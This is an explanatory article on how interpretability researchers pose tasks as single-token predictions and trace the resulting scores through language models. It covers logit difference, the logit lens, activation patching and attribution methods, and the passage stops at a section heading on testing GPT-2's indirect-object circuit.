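# Single-token prompt formats for locating decisions inside language models

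## How a question is reduced to one next-token prediction

A single-token prompt format poses a task so that a language model's whole answer is one token, a unit of text, at a position the researcher knows beforehand. A model may answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with a sentence or an essay, but it will probably continue "The capital of Australia is" with a city, and a researcher can then measure its preference among cities with a few numbers. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, uses such formats. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) knew of almost no mechanistic work on tasks with answers of several tokens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe most methods for finding circuits (the subset of a model's components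 that accounts for a behaviour) as explanations of one specific token.

### From text to scores

A model reads and writes text as tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. One run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, gives every vocabulary entry a score as the possible next token.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds to the vector at each position twice. An attention block adds information gathered from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on the position's own vector. With $h_\ell$ for the vector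 after layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row per vocabulary entry. The results are the logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i$ that sum to one:

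$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because the stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too, with one term for every component that wrote to the stream. The normalisation step changes this little because, as Barez and colleagues note, it acts roughly as a common rescaling for a fixed input. A researcher can therefore ask how much one component added to the score of " Canberra". After the softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, which is called the logit difference. If " Canberra" leads " Sydney" by 2, it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, whatever the logits of the other tokens.

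A forward pass produces logits at every position in the text, but only those at the last position predict the token that comes next. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to study that position. The read-out position is the position from which the model predicts the answer token. In most single-token formats, it is the last position in the prompt.

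### Why a free-form reply resists analysis

To write more than one token, the model runs in a loop. A program picks a token from the distribution, either the likeliest or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

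*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints two replies about Australia's capital. The small chat model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gives only the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A model trained with the paper's method opens with the same sentence but continues for a paragraph, which includes the false claims that Canberra is on the northern coast and is the country's largest city. The two replies agree on the decision of interest, which is which city is the capital.

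The probability that a model answers "Canberra" is the sum of the formula above over every reply that names Canberra as the capital, however it is worded. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, which is too many to sum over. Even very short answers can have several wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same finite probability, so a model can give a concept a high total probability even when no single wording of it scores well.

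A longer answer also makes it unclear which computation to examine. The six-word sentence takes at least six forward passes, and city names play little part in the pass that produces "The". A component that matters in that pass may have to do with prose style. Sun offers two ways to score several tokens together. The one that needs less compute assumes at each step that the earlier tokens were correct, so it captures only local effects. The other compares distributions over whole strings, which requires averaging over the model's possible outputs and becomes hard to compute as those outputs get longer.

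The text also doesn't show when the model settled on a city. It may have done so before writing "The". Or it may not have settled until the sixth word, when " Canberra" had a probability of 80% and " Sydney" 10%, and random sampling picked " Canberra". If sampling had picked " Sydney" instead, every later pass would have had Sydney in its input, and the rest of the reply might have defended that answer.

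### What a single-token format requires

Each answer must be a single token. " Canberra" and " Sydney" qualify in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for such work. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, lists both as single entries in GPT-2's vocabulary. Buenos Aires takes at least two tokens, so a researcher must drop it or score only its beginning. The few tokens that count as answers form the answer set.

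The answer tokens need to be chosen carefully, because a word with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the same word without one. In Llama 3.1, the letter "D" is entry 35 and " D" is entry 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two forms on multiple-choice prompts that end in "Answer:". On MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, all fifteen models scored higher when the letter's token included the space, though mostly by a point or two, and the choice of token changed which model ranked first. On another test, the gap exceeded 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B.

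The read-out position has to be one where the answer comes next. For a chat model, the obvious choice is just after the marker that opens the model's turn, but many models begin a sentence there instead of giving the answer directly. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The most likely token may lie outside the answer set, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may be a valid letter that isn't being used as the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which begins with the token "A". The paper fixes this with a prefill, a phrase such as "The correct option is:" placed at the start of the model's reply so that the next token must be the answer. Across fourteen benchmarks, prefilling raised the average accuracy of the paper's eight models by between 1.8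 and 25.9 points.

The measurement also needs a competing answer, because the logit of " Canberra" alone is hard to interpret. A component that raises it might raise every city name equally, and subtracting the logit of " Sydney" removes that shared part. The competitor should be a mistake the model could plausibly make, such as Sydney. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces a transcript in which a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, while reasoning about where the Sydney Opera House is, writes in passing that Sydney "is the capital".

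Finally, the model must be able to do the task in this form, and a model that can do it in conversation may still fail here. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored four chat models on MMLU twice, once by the first token's probabilities and once by the answer they wrote out. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% and 53.6%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that first-token scoring heavily misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write, and warned in particular about sensitive questions, where the written reply may be a refusal. These models are old and small, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Comparing the two scores takes little effort, so there is no good reason to skip it.

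### Answer-set mass

A researcher can compare the logits of " Canberra" and " Sydney" even when the model is likely to write something else. Suppose the two tokens have probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10 on one prompt, and 0.0074 and 0.0010 on another. The logit difference is 2 in both cases. But on the second prompt, over 99% of the probability lies on other tokens, so the logit difference only ranks two continuations the model would almost never produce.

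Answer-set mass guards against this. It is the total probability of the tokens in the answer set, which is 0.84 for the first prompt and 0.0084 for the second. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) formally defined this quantity in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* and worked out when the missing mass could change the answer. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. In general, other wordings cannot change the top answer when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers.

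They then put the same questions to six models in three ways: the question alone, the question with the options listed as text, and the question with lettered options. With one worked example in the prompt, lettered options brought the probability mass on the answer set close to 100% for every model, but accuracy did not always rise with it. Two of the older models trained only on next-token prediction, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best with the question alone, where their answer-set mass was lowest. The two strongest instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, needed the options in the prompt.

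In one of their controls, showing the models the MMLU options without any question raised the average answer-set mass from about zero to 67%. Adding the question raised mass by about 3 more points and accuracy by about 12. High answer-set mass therefore shows that the model has picked up the form of the answer, but not whether it has worked out the content. Low mass is more informative because it disqualifies the prompt.

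### One question in three formats

The Australian question fits all three of the main formats, with a different answer token or a different route to it in each.

| Format | Prompt | Correct token | Competing token | What the token stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | The capital of Australia is | " Canberra" | " Sydney" | A city |
| Multiple choice | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra Answer: ( | "B" | "A" | A place in the list |
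| Worked examples | France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Australia → | " Canberra" | " Sydney" | A city, under a rule the model has to infer |

The sentence completion is closest to what a model does in training, and its answer token has its ordinary meaning. Its weakness is that words outside the answer set can also follow the prompt. "The capital of Australia is" could continue with "a" (planned city) or "located" (inland), and each such word takes probability from the answer set. The exact wording can matter too. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) used five versions of this prompt, including "According to the textbook, the capital city of {subject} is", where {subject} is the country's name.

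In the multiple-choice version, few tokens besides a letter are plausible after the open bracket, so the mass is likely to be high. The letter has no meaning apart from the option it labels, so if the researcher swaps the two options, "A" becomes correct while the fact about Australia stays the same. The answer encoding is the rule that links each meaning to its token, here "B means Canberra". To use it, the model must connect the option's content to its letter, a step called symbol binding that the sentence completion does not require.

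The third prompt never mentions capitals, so the model has to infer the relation from two examples. These are ambiguous because Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries. A model that inferred "largest city" could reasonably answer " Sydney", so a low score for " Canberra" could mean that the model inferred a different relation, not that it doesn't know the capital. Adding "Canada → Ottawa" would remove the ambiguity, because Toronto is larger than Ottawa.

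### Reading an answer and deciding it

The read-out position is where the researcher reads the answer, but the model may have determined it earlier in the prompt and in an earlier layer. The logits depend only on the final vector at the read-out position, so everything that affects the answer must reach that position by the last layer. A large effect there is therefore guaranteed and does not show where the decision was made.

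*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model Qwen3-8B chooses between calling an external tool and replying in words. The first token of the output reveals the choice, because it is either a special marker that opens a tool call or ordinary text. The researchers built pairs of long prompts that differ in a single verb, so that the model calls the tool when asked to "write" a function but replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, to move states from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the copied state changed the answer when it came from the position of the verb. In later layers, the effect had moved to the final position of the prompt. At layer 24, copying the state at that final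 position restored the tool call in every held-out test prompt.

So the information that determines this choice starts at the verb and reaches the read-out position only partway up the network. The same could happen in the capital-city prompts. In "The capital of Australia is", the position of "Australia" already has access to "The capital of", so the model could retrieve Canberra there, before it processes "is". In the multiple-choice prompt, the last option's position has access to the question and both cities before the word "Answer" appears. It takes an experiment to find out whether a given model works out the answer that early, because the answer token alone doesn't show it.

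## How a score at one position is traced back through the network

To find where a model determines its answer, researchers need one number to trace back through the network. With a single-token format, that number is usually the logit difference between two answers.

### The logit difference as a sum

In logarithms, the softmax subtracts the same normaliser, $N = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, from every logit, so it cancels between two answers:

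$$\log p_a - \log p_b = (z_a - N) - (z_b - N) = z_a - z_b$$

The final layer normalisation is all that keeps this difference from being an exact sum over what each component wrote to the residual stream. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only the division is non-linear, so it helps to hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the run under study. The remaining steps combine with the rows of $W_U$ for " Canberra" and " Sydney" into one fixed direction $u$ and one constant $c$. Each attention block's output is itself a sum over its heads, which are units that each gather information from earlier positions in their own way. With $h_0$ for the position's initial vector, $o_k$ for the output of head $k$ and $f_\ell$ for the output of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$:

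$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(u\cdot h_0 + \sum_k u\cdot o_k + \sum_\ell u\cdot f_\ell\Big) + c$$

Splitting the score into these terms is called direct logit attribution. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has occurred twice. This adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever the rest of the network does, but the effect on that name's probability depends on how probable it already was.

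Direct logit attribution credits a component only for what it writes directly into the answer. If a head brings information about Australia to the last position, and a later feed-forward block turns it into Canberra, most of the credit goes to the feed-forward block. The head's term may be close to zero even though the answer depends on the head.

### The logit lens

The final normalisation and $W_U$ will accept the residual stream from any layer, not only the last:

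$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer, roughly as if the network had stopped there. The layer at which " Canberra" first reaches the top may not be where the model retrieved the fact.

Training pushes the final vector at each position towards predicting the next token. In "The capital of Australia is", the token after "Australia" is " is", so the lens will mostly show " is" at that position, even if the state there already contains information about Canberra for later positions to use. Tuomi (2026) demonstrates this in *Contrastive Projection* with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. At the word "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the late layers gave "is" as the top token. Subtracting one prompt's state from the other's removed this shared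 prediction and left a difference that pointed to place words such as "location" in one direction and money words such as "denomination" in the other. One position later, at "is", the same subtraction gave "Tokyo" and other capitals in one direction and "yen" and other currencies in the other.

So the absence of " Canberra" from the lens output at "Australia" is poor evidence that the model hasn't retrieved it. Middle layers are also hard to read because common words dominate the top of the ranking. For both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", Tuomi found words such as "not" and "more" at the top, and nothing about food or animals. The lens also can't show any part of the state that lines up with no token's direction.

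The words should also be read with caution. Tuomi chose the published examples from several hundred readings. In a control with five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same distinction appeared as almost entirely different words, with an average overlap of 0.08 between the top-ten word lists.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching, which Gong and colleagues used in their tool-calling study, changes a run, whereas direct logit attribution and the logit lens only describe it. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the method as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the capital-city example, the clean prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Japan is". The competing answer is now " Tokyo", the right answer to the corrupted prompt. The numbers below are illustrative.

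1. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its internal states. The logit of " Canberra" minus the logit of " Tokyo" is +4.
2. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt. The difference is −3.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one state with its saved clean version, for example the residual stream at the country's position after layer 10. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered state. The difference is now +2.25.

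To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.25-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = \frac{5.25}{7} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. A negative value means the patch pushed the answer further towards " Tokyo".

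Repeating the third run for every layer and position produces a map of where the relevant information sits. The country is the only token that differs, so copying its initial vector makes the run identical to the clean one, and recovery must be 1. Copying the vector at the final position after the last layer must also give 1, because the logits depend only on that vector. The rest of the map shows at which layers the effect leaves the country's position and whether it passes through other positions before reaching the final one.

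Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the whole residual stream first, then single blocks and heads. The last stage is path patching, which sends the copied state to only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

Patching several states at once is harder to interpret because the combined effect need not equal the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL in windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers, using prompts about facts. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A sharp peak in a plot of windowed effects may therefore come from several layers working together rather than from any one layer.

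### Matching the two prompts

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Replacing Australia with Japan finds components that represent which country the prompt is about, but not those that represent "the answer is a capital city", because their activations are much the same in both runs. To find those, a researcher could keep Australia and replace "capital" with "currency".

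The prompts must also line up token for token, because patching copies a state to the same position in the other run. "Australia" and "Japan" usually take one token each, so "is" is the fifth token in both prompts. "New Zealand" takes two, so "is" becomes the sixth. Patching the fifth position would then replace the state of "Zealand" with the state of "is", and the result would reflect a change of word and position as well as the change of country. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace words only with related words of the same token length.

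Even a trivial-looking mismatch between prompts can distort the comparison. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" by subtracting states, then changed "The" to "the" in the second prompt only. At layer 20, the highest-ranked food word fell from rank 3 to rank 12, though the food words had recovered by layer 24. In this model, the first token's vector is about twenty times as long as the others, so a small difference there can obscure the one under study.

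Adding random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key words corrupts the prompt without requiring a matching one, but it can give different results from swapping words. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a peak in the middle feed-forward layers two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words. They also looked at heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the end of a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. On clean prompts, these heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. With swapped names, they kept their usual pattern and followed the new roles. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, which is a good reason to prefer swapped words where the prompt allows it.

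### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run, as in the example above, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore " Canberra", given everything else in the corrupted run. A researcher can also copy a corrupted state into the clean run. If " Canberra" goes away, the clean state that was replaced is necessary, given everything else in the clean run. These two tests can pick out different components.

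Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" only if it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head's output does not bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, so a researcher who only restores states will find the neuron and miss the head. Breaking any one part of the circuit prevents the model from answering "Prize", so breaking the parts one at a time identifies them all.

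The opposite happens when either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Breaking one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar case in real models, where backup heads do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In earlier research they cite, this compensated for about 70% of the lost logit, which would make the original head look less than a third as important as it was.

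A recovery of 0.75 therefore shows only that, by layer 10, the state at that position contained information that distinguishes Australia from Japan and that later layers can use. It does not show that the model needs that state to answer " Canberra". It also does not show that the model retrieved the fact in layer 10, because the copied state includes the results of all the earlier layers.

### Where the metrics disagree

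The same patch can look different under another metric. Besides the logit difference, researchers use the probability of the right answer, its logarithm, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution $p$ is from that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{clean}} \log\frac{p_i^{\text{clean}}}{p_i}$$

The table adds illustrative probabilities to the example, along with a patch that only damages the model. It treats all tokens other than the two cities as one token to keep the KL divergence simple.

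| Run | Probability of " Canberra" | Probability of " Tokyo" | Log probability of " Canberra" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.82 | 0.015 | −0.20 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.04 | 0.80 | −3.22 | −3.0 | 2.42 |
| Restoring patch | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.27 | +2.25 | 0.04 |
| Damaging patch | 0.002 | 0.001 | −6.21 | +0.7 | 4.68 |

The restoring patch recovers 75% of the gap when measured by logit difference, 92% by probability, 97% by log probability and 98% by KL divergence. Once " Canberra" is the clear favourite, its probability has little room left to grow, so the last three metrics flatten out while the logit difference keeps rising. Probability also exaggerates effects near the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

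Zhang and Nanda found cases in which the choice of metric changed the conclusion, including a test of the influential hypothesis that models retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject. They patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With swapped words, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so which tokens mattered more depended on the metric.

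Another case involved two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely in the John and Mary sentences. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of about 0.027, so the probability metric missed that head, though the logit difference and the KL divergence both detected it. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both heads, while the logit difference could still detect them.

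The logit difference also has a serious weakness, shown in the last row of the table. The damaging patch raises it from −3 to +0.7, a recovery of 0.53, although the answer-set mass drops from 0.84 to 0.003 and neither city is likely any more. This can happen because the corrupted run strongly favours " Tokyo", so almost anything that disrupts the model will shrink that lead. Even a patch that left every token equally likely would bring the difference to zero and score 3/7, or 0.43. The other metrics in the table all correctly show the model moving further from the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking each answer's log probability separately.

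KL divergence avoids that error and counts any departure from the clean run, including one that makes the right answer too likely. But it also responds to changes unrelated to the question, such as a shift from " located" to " a" as the next word. Accuracy records only whether the top token is right, so it misses every effect too small to change the top token. Both pairs of recommendations favour the logit difference for locating components, and the example suggests reporting answer-set mass beside it.

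### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new run for every state it tests. A single layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, has 14,336 neurons, so testing each of them separately takes 14,336 runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run of each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change in each internal value would change a score. A single-token format suits this well because it provides one score to differentiate. With $M$ for that score and $a$ for an internal state, the estimated effect of restoring the state is

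$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla_a M$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a M$ comes from the corrupted run. The formula multiplies the size of the change by the slope at its starting point, so it is exact only if the slope stays the same all the way.

Attention is an obvious place for this estimate to fail. If all the other attention scores stay fixed, the weight that a head gives to one position follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) as that position's score rises. If a patch moves the input of this curve from −6 to +6, the weight rises from almost 0 to almost 1. But the curve is nearly flat at −6, so the slope there predicts a rise of only 0.03, which would make the position look unimportant.

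Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the rest of the network downstream of the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself. In three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, with $\delta$ for the change in the state and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$:

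$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

A second backward pass calculates this term without computing the whole matrix. For large changes, the method can split $\delta$ into several steps and apply the correction at each. The table gives the average error on the five components, such as attention heads, with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The score here was the log probability of the right token.

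| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on name completion in most models. In Pythia-410M, one step overshot and doubled the error, but five steps brought it below its starting value. The correction barely helped on factual prompts, which include those about capital cities. In those prompts, a random token replaced the third token, which is a cruder corruption than swapping one country for another. But a number-comparison task used the same kind of corruption, and five steps cut Llama's error on it from 19.5 to 6.5, so the corruption alone doesn't explain the weak result on factual prompts.

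In October 2026, a team that included both of these researchers published a different correction in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method patches a small cross-section of components exactly, takes the median error of the estimates, and adds it to the estimates of all the components it has not patched. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Taking the median from the largest estimates instead of the cross-section increased the error in eight of nine settings.

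They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For factual completions, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. That is a much better result than the second-order correction had on facts, but it uses a different error measure and concerns averages over many prompts. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the components measured for calibration were not representative. Since a correction can increase the error without any visible sign, attribution patching is best used to choose which components to check with exact patching.

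### Attribution graphs

Patching measures how much a component matters but doesn't show what information it carries, and one head or neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out to break the computation into smaller parts that people can interpret. They trained an auxiliary network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks using features, which are units that are each active on only a few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded tokens the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

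To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the outputs match exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. With these frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The strength of the link from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

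$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes between them. The input to each feature is then the sum of its incoming links, in the same way that the logit difference is a sum of contributions from heads and layers. An attribution graph shows these links, from the words of the prompt through the features to the logits at one chosen position. The full graph can have millions of links, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. It typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

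For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the test model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph had two main routes to this answer. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of sports in general. The other ran from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". The researchers checked these routes by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features greatly lowered the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected from the graph. Such tests are needed because the replacement model can produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original.

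Freezing the attention patterns leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem without a replacement model or patching, by identifying the signals that cause each head to attend to a given pair of tokens.

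In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps a model took to produce a particular output. Each graph starts from the logits at one position, so it explains one output token at a time. If a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the words "The capital of Australia is" are part of the input in a graph for " Canberra". Explaining why the model wrote those earlier words takes a separate graph for each token.

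## Sentence-completion prompts

A sentence-completion prompt is a sentence cut off just before the word of interest, such as "The capital of Australia is". It is also called a cloze prompt, after a reading test that the journalism scholar Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953. Taylor removed words from a passage at regular intervals and counted how many of them readers could restore, as a measure of how readable the passage was. His readers could use the words on both sides of a gap, but a left-to-right language model can use only the words before it, so the gap has to come last, after everything needed for the answer.

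In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg used unfinished sentences to test whether neural networks had learned that verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". LAMA, a collection of tests that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, tested factual knowledge with statements such as "Dante was born in", and included only facts with a one-token answer. Interpretability researchers later used the format, which had first served to measure accuracy, to study how models arrive at their answers.

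### Building a template

Researchers usually write a few templates, which are sentences with slots, and fill the slots at random to produce thousands of prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses fifteen templates in which one person gives something to another. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is Mary, the indirect object. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every filler was one token long, so each role fell at the same position in all prompts from one template. The researchers also used each template with the first two names in reverse order, so that a model could not find the answer from its position in the sentence.

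A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one word and have different answers. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from Mary to John. But both prompts contain a repeated name, so a component that only detects repetition may behave much the same on both. Wang and colleagues therefore built their corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar of the original but have no repeated name and no single right answer.

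### The indirect-object circuit

The study examined GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Its main metric was the logit difference between the right name and the giver's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so much of the rest went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This figure may be lower because the right name has to beat every other token, not just the other name.

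A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to look for heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists them in roughly the order they act on the example sentence.

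| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send the same signal by another route |
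| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | The last word | Mostly take over when the name-mover heads are missing |

To check whether the name-mover heads copy names, the researchers passed the internal state for a name through each head's weights and converted the output to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers found the backup heads when they disabled all three name-mover heads and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

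The S-inhibition heads could turn later heads away from "John" by passing on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these two signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When the outputs indicated the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured John. When they indicated the right position but the wrong name, it fell only to 1.77. A simple sum fits all the combinations fairly well:

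$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name. This difference is hard to see from the output, which is always a name.

### Testing the circuit

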